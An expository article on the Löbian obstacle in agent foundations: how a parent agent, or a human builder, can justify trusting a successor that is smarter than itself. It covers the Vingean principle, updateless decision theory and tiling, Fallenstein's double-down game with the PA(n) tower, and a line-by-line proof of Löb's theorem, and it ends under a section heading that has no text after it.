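# Can an Agent Trust a Successor Smarter Than Itself? Self-Modification and the Löbian Trust Problem

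## What it means for a parent agent to trust its child

In decision theory and AI theory, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents can build other agents or rewrite their own program. The original agent is the *parent*, and the agent it builds or becomes is its *child*, or successor. Before going ahead, a parent needs grounds for believing that the child will serve the parent's goals. Such grounds are easy to find when the parent can work out everything the child will do. They are much harder to find when the child is smarter, and parents that rely on mathematical proof face an obstacle in Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Most work on the question concerns AI systems that improve themselves, but people who build AI systems are parents in the same sense, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls their case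 perhaps the more important one.

Agent A wants to build agent B, which has the same goals as A but more memory and faster processors. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave this example in the forum discussion under Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012), as the kind of case that interested him most. To illustrate, suppose A runs the gates of a reservoir, with the goal of supplying a town with water and never letting the dam overflow. B will take over the gates. It can follow ten thousand weather forecasts where A can follow a hundred, so it will sometimes open a gate that A would have kept shut. A cannot check all those decisions before it builds B, because if it could, it would not need B. Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff turned this remark into a requirement on theories of trust, the Vingean principle. A can still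 inspect B's design, including the goal and the rules of reasoning in its source code.

An agent that rewrites itself is also creating a child. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), an action determines both what the agent does to the outside world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the agent's internal state afterwards. Changing its code is therefore one action among others, and so is leaving it alone, which amounts to choosing an identical child. Older models such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, take for granted that the agent's future versions will choose the best actions. An agent in the newer model has to convince itself of this, as it would for any other part of its environment. A can then judge a small patch, a complete redesign and no change at all with the same tools. There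 is also no need to define where A ends, which would be difficult if A moved its program onto several computers at once.

"Smarter" can mean three things here. A child may have more *computing power* and so do the same reasoning as its parent, only faster; given unlimited time, the parent would reach every conclusion the child reaches. A child may have a *stronger logic*, with axioms that let it prove statements the parent could not prove however long it ran. Or it may make *better estimates*. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the need for estimates with a box that holds a Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly which machine is in the box and still not know where the ball will come out, because the machine is too intricate to trace. That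 person can only put a probability on each chute, and some people will do that better than others.

As Yudkowsky described it, B has more computing power. This will often improve its estimates too, since refining an estimate takes time. But it does not give B a stronger logic, because a fast machine and a slow one with the same axioms and rules can in principle prove the same theorems. Fallenstein reports that Yudkowsky originally asked how an AI could replace itself with a better version that believes in as much mathematics as the original. This requires the child's logic to be at least as strong as the parent's, and most of the difficulty comes from that requirement.

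Trust in a child's goals is also different from trust in its competence. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would play against Garry Kasparov, but they had studied how it searched through possible games. The article *Vingean reflection* describes how this let them conclude that Deep Blue was trying to win and that it reasoned effectively to that end. Either belief could have been false while the other was true. Suppose that B has exactly A's goal, but a flaw in its logic lets it prove the false statement that opening gate 3 tonight cannot flood the valley. B will flood the valley in pursuit of the right goal. If B instead had flawless logic but the goal of storing as much water as possible, it might do the same damage. The example assumes that A and B have identical goals, but A still has to find out whether it can rely on B's conclusions. Löb's theorem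 makes this difficult, and getting the child's goals right does not remove the difficulty.

### Proof, and what a logic can prove about itself

An engineer would normally test B before handing over the reservoir. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) explains why he and Herreshoff studied parents that demand something like a proof instead. A self-improving agent may rewrite itself many times, so even a small independent risk of catastrophe at each rewrite accumulates. If that risk is one in a thousand, a chain of a thousand rewrites has about a 63 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Tests on sample problems leave this kind of risk at every rewrite, while proofs remove it if their axioms are true.

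Yudkowsky conceded that a realistic AI would work very differently. One commenter objected that there are so many possible models of a future AI that work on any single one has almost no chance of being relevant. Yudkowsky answered that we need some exact model before we can say exactly what it fails to do. Fallenstein and Soares offer a narrower defence, which seems to me to avoid that dispute. They argue that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about source code.

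A may be able to prove that B's program never issues a certain command when the river gauge reads above four metres, but it cannot prove that the gauge works or that the forecast is right.

A *formal proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it. *Peano Arithmetic*, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. In PA, S(x) means the number after x, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). These prove that 1 + 1 = 2, since S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)). PA's statements are only about numbers, but programs and proofs are texts, and any text can be encoded as a number. PA can therefore express statements about what a program will do and about what PA itself proves.

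A logic is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction. PA with "0 = 1" as an extra axiom, for example, is inconsistent. An inconsistent logic proves every statement, including both "B is safe" and "B is not safe". *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* states that a consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency if it contains PA and a program can list its axioms. PA, for instance, does not prove "PA never proves 0 = 1". Adding that sentence as an axiom gives a stronger logic, which cannot prove its own consistency either.

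*Soundness* is a stronger property than consistency. A logic is sound if everything it proves is true. For example, adding the axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" to PA gives a logic that is consistent, by Gödel's theorem, but unsound, because the axiom is false. A parent has reason to care about soundness because a child that acts on what it proves can go badly wrong if some of it is false.

Löb's theorem is about a logic's ability to vouch for its own proofs. Let L be a logic of the kind that Gödel's theorem covers, write L ⊢ C for "L proves C", and let □C be the sentence in the language of L which states that L proves C. Then, for every sentence C:

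If L ⊢ (□C → C), then L ⊢ C.

In words, if L proves "if L proves C, then C is true", then L already proves C. Most people would grant □C → C for any C, at least for a logic they believe in. For example, someone who believes that PA is sound will agree that if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then the conjecture is true. But PA proves this conditional only if it proves the conjecture itself. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which C is "0 = 1", because "if L proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is another way of saying that L is consistent.

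Now let A and B both use L, and let C be "opening gate 3 tonight is safe". A would like to argue that B opens the gate only after proving C, and that C must therefore be true. This argument requires □C → C, which A can prove only if it can prove C without B's help. This difficulty is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

*Quining* means writing a program that can refer to its own source code. An English version is the instruction `print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"`. Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces it exactly. An agent that can refer to its own code in this way can compare it with a proposed child's code.

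*Expected utility* is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that A scores a season at the reservoir from 0 to 100 and is sure of 60 if it keeps the gates itself. If B would score 90 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2, building B has an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76, so an A that maximises expected utility builds B even without a proof that B is safe.

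### Two definitions of trust

In the work that began with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, a parent trusts a child if it can prove the child safe. The essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* puts this in terms of the child's reasoning: to trust another agent is to prove formally that its conclusions will be true. What counts as safe varies with the model. For the reservoir it could be that no action of B's ever makes the dam overflow. Fallenstein and Soares use a comparison with a default action, such as doing nothing. Their agent, having made observation o, takes a new action a only if it has a proof that

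EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default action),

where EU stands for expected utility. Building a child is one such action.

Demski and colleagues define trust by preference instead. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the other agent. They add that such a claim only makes sense relative to a particular set of possible modifications. The two agents can be the same agent at different times, so the definition also covers self-modification.

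A can trust B under one definition but not the other. Suppose A proves that B will never let the dam overflow, but still wants to change B because another version would waste less water. A then trusts B by the proof test but not by the preference test. If A has no proof about B but expects every available modification to make matters worse, it trusts B only by the preference test. That test also depends heavily on which modifications are available. If the only one would make B slower, A will leave B alone even if B is badly designed. And since A judges by its own estimates, it may be content with a child that is in fact dangerous. A proof in a sound logic rules that out, at least for the kind of danger the proof covers.

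The preference test leads to the idea of *tiling*. Properties of an agent tile if agents with those properties have no wish to change them, so that they pass from parent to child to grandchild like a repeating pattern of floor tiles. Demski and colleagues doubt that a desirable property will generally tile by itself. For example, B's caution about floods is of little use to later generations if B replaces its method of estimating flood risk. Anyone arguing that the caution persists must therefore show that the method does too.

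### How the question developed

Yudkowsky raised the problem in a talk on open problems in "Friendly AI", his term for AI that is safe and beneficial to people. Fallenstein's 2012 post applied it to a toy game. The first proof had an error, which Fallenstein acknowledged before posting a second attempt, and in the comments Wei Dai offered a solution that used quining. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined their work at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, and released the draft of their paper on tiling agents in 2013. In March of that year, Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presented Paul Christiano's attempt to avoid the problem by using probabilities, and in April Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Researchers continued to work mainly with formal proof for some time. In "Vingean Reflection", which MIRI published in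 January 2015, Fallenstein and Soares reviewed the work on proof-based agents. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* describes formal proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor, and the usual framework of expected utility maximisation as failing to reflect the Vingean principle. Ten years later, Demski and colleagues proved tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, though they describe these results as mathematical sketches.

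## A child whose every action is computed in advance

Suppose that A, the agent at the reservoir, works out what B will do for every possible gauge reading before building B. A can then judge B as it would judge a written timetable for the gates. The Löbian obstacle does not arise, because A checks each action directly instead of relying on B's proofs. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory (UDT), suggested in the discussion under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* that one version of UDT already puts an agent in this position.

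### One policy for all copies

Under UDT, an agent does what it would have committed itself to before it observed anything. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, paying has an expected value of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45, compared with $0 for refusing. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that reasons only from what it now knows expects paying to lose it $10, so it refuses.

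That agent's earlier self could foresee the refusal exactly and would still want to rewrite its later self to pay. A parent must therefore approve of a child's actions, as well as know them, to trust the child. UDT removes this source of disagreement, because the agent still chooses after the toss as it would have wished to beforehand.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chose one action at a time. In 2010 he replaced it with UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, meaning one action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which an agent presses a red or green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and has it press again. Pressing green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and one of each earns nothing. UDT 1.0 may press red because it expects its other self to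 press red. UDT 1.1 compares all four possible policies and presses green in both rounds.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the procedure out as an algorithm. For every policy f, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world. U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is the weight that the agent gives to that history if it follows f. The agent does all this before it receives any input, and keeps the policy f* with the highest score. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X), and it never needs to calculate an expected utility again. The weights M come from what Dai called a mathematical intuition, and McAllister remarks that Dai did not explain precisely how it works.

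To address the trust problem, Dai replaced the intuition with a proof system. He considered an AI that can either create a copy of itself to act in the world or do nothing. An ordinary proof-based agent cannot justify creating the copy, because it cannot prove that the copy won't do something worse than nothing. For each policy, UDT 1.1 assumes "I follow this policy" and proves what utility results. Because the copy runs the same code, this assumption also determines what the copy does.

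Suppose that, at the reservoir, doing nothing is worth 60, building a copy that opens gate 3 at high water is worth 90, and building one that keeps the gate shut is worth 20. The agent proves these three values and picks the policy "build, then open". The value of 90 already accounts for everything the copy will do, so the agent does not need a separate proof that the copy is safe. Dai added that the same reasoning covers variants that the agent can prove equivalent to itself, and he called this a quining solution. Demski and colleagues also note that UDT's definition is in a sense circular, because the agent chooses its policy by reasoning about that policy, and that quines resolve the circularity.

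### Why such a child cannot choose better than its parent

Yudkowsky granted in his reply that many kinds of parent would trust a child if they knew its exact strategy at "compile time", that is, before the child starts to run. But he thought this left out the case that mattered. If a parent can precompute the child's exact actions, he wrote, "the child can't be smarter than the parent". His argument is short, and it helps to spell it out:

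1. Before building B, A can compute what B will do in every situation that B could meet.
2. A can therefore write a table that lists each situation together with B's action. This table is B's policy.
3. A can follow the table itself, or give it to a device that only looks up entries.
4. A or the device would then act exactly as B would have acted, and the results would be the same.
5. So B makes no choice that was beyond A's reach. It may still be faster or more convenient.

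*Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, uses the chess program Deep Blue as an example. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. To build a program that played better than they did, its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves. Another Arbital article, *Vinge's Principle*, adds the proviso "without machine aid", because the programmers could have found each move by running the program, which would have taken as much computation as Deep Blue itself used. Similarly, if A can simulate B in every situation, A already has the computing power that B was supposed to add.

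The argument matters only where better choices are available. *What is Vinge's principle?* restricts the claim to "rich" domains, those too complicated for an agent of the given intelligence to make perfect decisions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because each of its nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought, which allows at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions. A parent that has worked out the best moves in every position can foresee a perfect child's play, except for its choice between equally good moves. The parent loses nothing by building a child this predictable, because no other child could play better.

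Suppose instead that B searches for proofs in a stronger logic than A's. A can still trace the search, because it can check that a line follows from some axioms without believing them. A may then find out that B will open gate 3 tonight, and it could open the gate itself. But A may have no proof of its own that opening the gate is safe, in which case it can copy B but, by the proof test, still does not trust B. Yudkowsky's argument shows that A could do whatever B does, but not that A would have had reason to.

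Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if we credit parent A with all the thinking it can do before child B starts. A may be slow and still have months to design a child that must act within a second. Suppose A needs an hour to decide what B should do in one situation, and the rains are a year away. If B has thirteen yes-or-no sensors, it can meet 2¹³ = 8,192 different situations. A year has 8,760 hours, so A can finish a table of B's actions in time. In a flash flood, B looks up the answer at once, whereas A would need an hour to work it out afresh. B performs far better than A during the flood, even though A chose all of B's actions in advance. A fourteenth sensor would double the table to 16,384 entries, and A could no longer finish it in time.

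UDT 1.1 needs even more computation than this if it runs as McAllister describes. A fills in its table one situation at a time, which is enough when the right action in one situation does not depend on the actions in the others. UDT 1.1 instead compares entire tables. With 8,192 situations and two actions in each, it has 2⁸¹⁹² tables to score, a number with 2,467 digits. One commenter disputed Yudkowsky's objection with a case in which a parent recognises its child as equivalent to itself without computing the child's actions. Dai wrote later in the thread that something less "brute force" would ultimately be necessary, whether or not UDT 1.1 was a correct solution.

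### Counting the cases

Yudkowsky later gave a second argument, which turns on the number of cases. A parent that reasons case by case has to consider every combination of what the child senses, what the child does and what state the world is in. This requires

sensor states × actions × world states ≤ the number of cases the parent can consider.

Every additional yes-or-no sensor doubles the left-hand side. Yudkowsky concluded that such a child must in general be logarithmically smaller than its parent. For example, a parent that can consider 10¹⁸ cases can handle at most 59 yes-or-no items in total across the child's sensors, its choices and the facts about the world, since 2⁵⁹ is below 10¹⁸ and 2⁶⁰ is above it. Doubling the parent's capacity allows one more item.

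If B has 100 yes-or-no sensor inputs, it can face 2¹⁰⁰ situations, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A parent that checked 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about 1.27 × 10¹² seconds, or roughly 40,000 years. If B can also open or shut each of four gates, the parent must check 16 actions in each situation, which raises the time to about 640,000 years. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts about the valley would multiply that by 1,024.

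A hundred inputs is not many, because Demski and colleagues treat an agent's memory as part of what it observes, so past readings count as well as present ones. If B has a single gauge that reports once an hour whether the water is above four metres, and B remembers the reports, it will have a hundred inputs after just over four days. If B can run indefinitely, the set of possible observations is infinite and nobody can write out the table.

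Exhaustive tables are impossible at this scale, but general reasoning about a program can cover any number of cases at once. A circuit that adds two fifty-digit binary numbers also has 100 yes-or-no inputs, and nobody could test all 1.27 × 10³⁰ combinations. But an engineer can check the eight possible combinations of two digits and a carry in one column of the sum, then show that if the columns so far are correct, the next one will be too. This proves that the circuit is correct for every pair of numbers.

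The adder also shows that a parent can know a child's whole policy without having a table of it. The engineer can work out by hand what the circuit will output for any pair of numbers, only more slowly. So a child can face too many situations to list without being smarter than its parent. Yudkowsky's original objection depends on whether there are situations in which the parent could not work out the child's action even if it considered that situation alone.

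A can also prove general facts about its child B without predicting each of B's actions. If the last stage of B's program blocks any command to shut the gates at high water, A can prove from this stage alone that B will never issue one, without knowing which gate B will open on a given night.

### A tiling theorem for UDT 1.1

Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world meets a condition they call Policy Fairness. The proof is short but relies on a way of comparing a policy that includes self-modification with one that does not.

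As before, a policy π gives one action for each observation. Some actions are self-modifying, which here means they overwrite other entries in the policy. Every self-modifying action a has a counterpart â that looks the same to an outside observer but changes nothing in the agent. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to use the iron.

One can now remove a self-modification from a policy by replacing a with â and writing the changes that a would have made directly into the policy. The *effective policy*, eff(π), is the result of repeating this until no self-modification remains. It produces the same outward behaviour as π. Here is a small case at the reservoir:

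| Observation | Policy π | Effective policy eff(π) |
|---|---|---|
| Spring inspection | Rewrite the flood-warning entry to "open gate 3" | Go through the motions of rewriting |
| Flood warning | Keep gate 3 shut | Open gate 3 |

As written, π keeps the gate shut during a flood. But the spring inspection comes first, so an agent that starts with π will open the gate.

The procedure does not always end. Suppose the spring action rewrites the summer entry, and the new summer action rewrites the spring entry back to what it was. Removing either modification then brings back the other, indefinitely. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that eff(π) always exists and is unique. They also assume that every self-modification always succeeds and has the same effect regardless of what the policy contained before.

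Write EU(π) for the expected utility of having policy π, judged by the agent's beliefs before any observation. *Policy Fairness* is the assumption that, for any two policies,

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then EU(π₁) = EU(π₂).

A world is fair in the intended sense if an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it comes to do it. A world that punishes agents for walking east is fair, because they can walk in another direction, but one that punishes them for being written in C++ instead of Python is unfair. Every tiling theorem seems to need a fairness assumption like this. If an inspector fined all agents that still had their original code, any agent would have a reason to rewrite itself, however good its decisions were.

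**Theorem.** Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

**Proof.** Let π be a policy that includes self-modification. Its effective policy eff(π) includes none, so applying the procedure again changes nothing: eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). This means that π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness EU(π) = EU(eff(π)). Every self-modifying policy is therefore matched by a policy that does not self-modify and is worth exactly as much, so it cannot be better than all of them. ∎

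In the reservoir case, if π is worth 80, then so is eff(π), the policy in the right-hand column. UDT 1.1 considers both from the start and gains nothing by choosing π, which involves a rewrite. But the theorem allows ties, so the agent might still choose π. Its code would then change, but it would behave the same as under eff(π). This is compatible with trust by the preference test.

Policy Fairness excludes some ordinary reasons for building a child. Suppose a new processor would let an agent make the same decisions using half the electricity. The effective policy would be unchanged, so under Policy Fairness the saving must be worth nothing. UDT 1.1 also cannot get better decisions from an upgrade, because it has already found the best available policy by the time it acts. The model therefore leaves out A's reason for wanting B, which was that B could work out things A could not.

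Demski and colleagues call the result "not very satisfying" because a single maximisation selects the whole policy, so the agent does not really make two decisions at different points, where it could trust one while making the other. The agent could repeat the calculation at each decision instead of storing the answer, but it would still do no significant reasoning about its other selves. Demski and colleagues also consider it infeasible to build powerful agents this way, since a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when a situation arises. They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, in which the agent chooses each action without being certain what it will choose elsewhere.

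### The Vingean principle

The *Vingean principle* is that a parent's trust should not depend on knowing the child's particular actions. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who described the arrival of minds greater than our own as "a place where extrapolation breaks down". Arbital points out, however, that as we become more confident of a chess program's strength, we become surer that it will win but less sure of its next move. Similarly, a parent that builds a smarter child has to base its trust on what it can know about the child in general.

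The principle has a weaker and a stronger version. Demski and colleagues ask that results about tiling allow for a parent that cannot predict what the child will do. A parent that can predict the child's actions may still use those predictions. According to Arbital, the parent must approve the child's design without knowing exactly what the child will sense, what its internal state will be or what it will do. That requirement is too strong for a child that plays tic-tac-toe, and is best read as applying to smarter children in rich domains.

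Yudkowsky's own wording, from the MIRI workshop of April 2013, is about the form of the parent's reasoning: the child's actions and sensor values should not appear "outside of quantifiers". A *quantifier* is a phrase such as "for every" or "there is", which lets a sentence speak about many things without naming any of them. A breaks the rule if it reasons as follows: "If the gauge reads 3.1 metres, B will open gate 2, and that is safe. If the gauge reads 3.2 metres, B will open gate 3, and that is safe." Each sentence names a particular reading and a particular action, and A needs another one for every situation that B could meet. A keeps to the rule if it reasons like this instead:

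For every reading s and action a, if B takes a on s, then B has proved that a is safe on s.

This sentence does not get longer if the child has a hundred sensors instead of one. A may be able to establish it by inspecting the part of B's program that checks for a proof before B moves a gate.

The rule about quantifiers keeps the parent from relying on a list of cases, so its reasoning could still work for a child whose actions it cannot foresee. The rule does not guarantee that the child is smarter. The statement "For every x and y, the circuit outputs x + y" satisfies it, yet an engineer can use that statement to predict everything the adder will do.

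A learns from the sentence about s and a only that B has proved its actions safe. If A and B use the same logic, the Löbian obstacle still keeps A from concluding that those actions are safe.

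## A child that proves its actions safe in the parent's own logic

Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* reduces the Löbian obstacle to a game simple enough to show exactly where A's reasoning about B's proofs fails.

### The double-down game

The player starts with a score of 1. Professor Quirrell, a character from the Harry Potter books, chooses a computer program and shows the player its source code. The player then has three options:

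- take the winnings, which ends the game and pays out the score;
- double down, which doubles the score and leads to another round;
- self-destruct, which ends the game and forfeits the score.

In the next round Quirrell shows a new program, but the player no longer decides. The program from the previous round examines the new one and picks one of the three options. If it doubles down, the new program decides in the round after that, and so on. Quirrell will cause a self-destruction if he can.

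Doubling down on a program corresponds to building a child, which may then build a child of its own. Fallenstein wanted to isolate the question of whether a rewrite destroys an agent's values, so the game only separates safe programs from unsafe ones and doesn't rank the safe ones. The right move is to double down on a safe program and take the winnings when Quirrell offers an unsafe one.

A program can be unsafe even if it never self-destructs. Let Boom be a program that always self-destructs and Gullible a program that always doubles down. If the player accepts Gullible, the score rises to 2. Quirrell then shows Boom to Gullible, which doubles down and raises the score to 4. In the third round, Boom destroys everything. In general, a program p is *unsafe* if there is a sequence of programs, starting with p, in which each doubles down on the next until one of them self-destructs. Otherwise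 p is *safe*. A program that always takes the winnings is safe, but it never increases the score.

### A tower of logics

Fallenstein then described a series of players that look for proofs of safety. Each one uses a logic from the following tower:

PA(0) is PA.

PA(n + 1) is PA(n) plus, for every formula C, the axiom "if PA(n) proves C, then C".

PA(1) therefore adds to PA the claim that PA is sound, PA(2) adds the claim that PA(1) is sound, and so on. Each logic is stronger than the one below it. For instance, PA(1) proves that PA never proves 0 = 1, but PA cannot prove this about itself. If PA is sound, so is every logic in the tower, because each new axiom is then a true statement about the level below.

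The player AI(n) uses PA(n). When Quirrell shows it a program p, it goes through the first 3^^^3 theorems of PA(n). If one of them is "p is safe", it doubles down, and otherwise it takes the winnings. The number 3^^^3 is a finite tower of powers (3 to the power of 3 and so on) that contains 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

Suppose that AI(7) is in control and Quirrell shows it AI(6). Write □₆X for "PA(6) proves X". PA(7) can prove that AI(6) is safe in five steps:

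1. For every program q, if AI(6) doubles down on q, then □₆(q is safe). This follows from AI(6)'s source code.
2. For every program q, if □₆(q is safe), then q is safe. This is one of the axioms that PA(7) adds to PA(6).
3. Therefore AI(6) doubles down only on safe programs.
4. AI(6) never self-destructs. This also follows from its source code.
5. If AI(6) were unsafe, some sequence starting with AI(6) would end in self-destruction. By step 4, AI(6) would have to double down on the next program in the sequence, and that program would be unsafe too. This contradicts step 3, so AI(6) is safe.

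This proof is short, so AI(7) finds it among its 3^^^3 theorems and doubles down. Step 2 covers all programs at once because the formula C in the axiom may contain a variable. Fallenstein and Soares make the variable explicit by writing such axioms in the form "for every n, if the logic proves φ(n), then φ(n)". The proof also satisfies the Vingean principle, since its only mention of the programs that AI(6) might accept is the phrase "for every program q".

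Suppose Quirrell shows AI(7) a copy of itself. Step 1 still works with 7 in place of 6. But step 2 becomes "for every program q, if □₇(q is safe), then q is safe", which is an axiom of PA(8) but not of PA(7). AI(8) would accept AI(7) by this argument, but AI(7) has to take the winnings. This does AI(7) no harm, but if PA is sound, the copy it rejected is safe, and its copies could have kept doubling the score for as long as Quirrell kept offering them.

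Even if Quirrell offers the players in descending order, the doubling soon ends. Say the player accepts AI(7), AI(7) accepts AI(6), and so on until AI(1) accepts AI(0), for eight doublings and a score of 256. AI(0) uses plain PA, which has no axiom about the soundness of any logic, so it cannot use the five steps to accept any player AI(n), and it takes the 256 points. Starting from AI(1000) would postpone the end by 993 rounds. Fallenstein considered ways around this, including a logic with an adjustable level, PA_K, and players that recognise their own code by quining.

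### Why PA(7) cannot prove the missing step

PA(7) lacks an axiom that says its own proofs of safety are correct, but it might still be able to prove this from the axioms it has. Löb's theorem rules that out. The proof of the theorem uses three facts about provability, which hold for every logic L of the kind Gödel's theorem covers and for all sentences X and Y:

(a) If L ⊢ X, then L ⊢ □X. Given a finished proof, L can verify that it is one.

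(b) L ⊢ □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). A proof of X → Y and a proof of X together make a proof of Y.

(c) L ⊢ □X → □□X. L can prove that fact (a) holds for L.

It also uses a sentence that refers to itself, by a device much like quining. For every sentence C, there is a sentence R such that

L ⊢ R ↔ (□R → C).

In words, R is "if L proves this very sentence, then C". Now assume that L ⊢ □C → C. The theorem says that L must then prove C, and it does so as follows:

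| Line | L proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R → (□R → C) | One half of the equivalence that defines R |
| 2 | □(R → (□R → C)) | Fact (a), from line 1 |
| 3 | □R → □(□R → C) | Fact (b), from line 2 |
| 4 | □R → (□□R → □C) | Line 3 and fact (b) |
| 5 | □R → □□R | Fact (c) |
| 6 | □R → □C | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □R → C | Line 6 and the assumption □C → C |
| 8 | R | Line 7 and the other half of the equivalence |
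| 9 | □R | Fact (a), from line 8 |
| 10 | C | Lines 7 and 9 |

The first six lines hold for any sentence C, true or false. They show only that if R had a proof, C would have one too. Line 7 uses the assumption, which lets L go from "C has a proof" to C itself. A wants to take the same step when it reasons about B's proofs.

In the game, let C be "Boom is safe". If PA(7) could prove the missing step for every program, it could prove "if □₇(Boom is safe), then Boom is safe". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that Boom is safe. PA(7) can also prove from Boom's source code that Boom is not safe, so it would be inconsistent, and AI(7) would double down on Boom. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* states more generally that a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent.

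### Agents that act on proofs about their goals

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff met the same difficulty in a model closer to the reservoir, where an agent has a goal and many possible actions. The abstract of their paper in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013) calls these "tiling" agents, because they approve the construction of agents much like themselves. Such an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action will either achieve the goal or change nothing of importance. We will call this outcome G.

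Let A and B both follow this rule and both use the logic L. By reading B's source code, A can prove:

For every action b, if B takes b, then L proves "if B takes b, then G".

To approve of B, A needs something slightly different:

For every action b, if B takes b, then G.

A also has to show that no harm follows if B does nothing, which may be easy. To get from the first statement to the second, A needs the principle that whatever L proves about B's actions is true, but Löb's theorem prevents A from proving that principle.

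A like-minded child therefore poses a harder problem for A than an ordinary tool does. When A opens gate 3 itself, it first proves "if I open gate 3, then G" and then acts on that proof, without having to prove that its proofs are reliable. A has to consider reliability only when it judges actions whose proofs it has not seen.

Fallenstein and Soares show how odd this is by dividing their agent, which departs from its default action only when it has a proof, into two parts. A clever but not fully trusted *suggester* proposes an action with a proof, and a simple *verifier* checks the proof. People who believe the agent's logic is sound can see that the agent will never do worse than the default. They would like the agent to use the same argument to approve a child of the same design, but the argument relies on the soundness of the logic, which the agent cannot prove.

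If the missing principle is added to the logic as an axiom, the logic proves that every action the child could take is at least as good as the child's default action, which would make the default the worst policy. It proves this for any default, including one that the programmers chose because it was harmless.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile, has the same problem. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it cannot approve a new Gödel machine that uses the same logic to check proofs. They also found that it cannot justify any rewrite, because it would have to prove that rewriting is better than carrying on as it is. It cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, and if that logic were inconsistent, the machine might approve anything, including, by luck, the best possible policy. It therefore cannot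 rule out that carrying on would turn out perfectly.

### Strength of logic and speed

AI(7)'s refusal to accept its copy has nothing to do with computing power. Let AI(6)* be a version of AI(6) that searches the first 3^^^^3 theorems of PA(6), which is far more than 3^^^3. Like AI(6), it doubles down on a program only if PA(6) proves that program safe. The five steps of the earlier proof don't depend on how many theorems the child searches, so AI(7) can accept AI(6)* by the same proof, even though AI(6)* does vastly more computation than AI(7) can.

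AI(6)* may be able to do things that AI(7) cannot. Suppose that PA(6) proves some program q safe, but that the shortest proof is too long for AI(7) to find, even in its own stronger logic. If Quirrell presented q, AI(7) would take the winnings, whereas AI(6)* would find the proof and double down. AI(7) can trust AI(6)* to do this without knowing that q exists.

However, AI(6)* has a weaker logic than AI(7), and more searching can't make up for that. Let Tripwire be a program that self-destructs if the next program contains, say in a comment, a proof of 0 = 1 in PA(6), and otherwise takes the winnings. Tripwire is safe if and only if PA(6) is consistent. PA(7) proves that PA(6) is consistent, so AI(7) accepts Tripwire. By Gödel's theorem, PA(6) cannot prove its own consistency, so AI(6)* takes the winnings rather than accept Tripwire.

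Whether AI(7) can use the five-step argument depends only on the child's logic:

| Child | Computing power compared with AI(7) | Logic compared with AI(7) | Does the argument work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI(6) | Same | Weaker | Yes |
| AI(6)* | Far more | Weaker | Yes |
| AI(7) | Same | Same | No |
| AI(8), searching half as many theorems | Less | Stronger | No |

In the reservoir example, A could not use this argument to accept even an exact copy of itself, so B's better hardware is not the obstacle. A could accept a B with the same hardware and a weaker logic, but that B might have to leave a gate shut because it could not prove that opening it was safe, even when A could.

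*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* also applies the result to people. If a person building an AI system must prove beforehand that its conclusions will be true, the system's reasoning has to be strictly weaker than the person's. This does not limit speed, so a mathematician could accept a machine that searches a billion times faster, provided the mathematician can prove its axioms sound.

### Safety is undecidable in general

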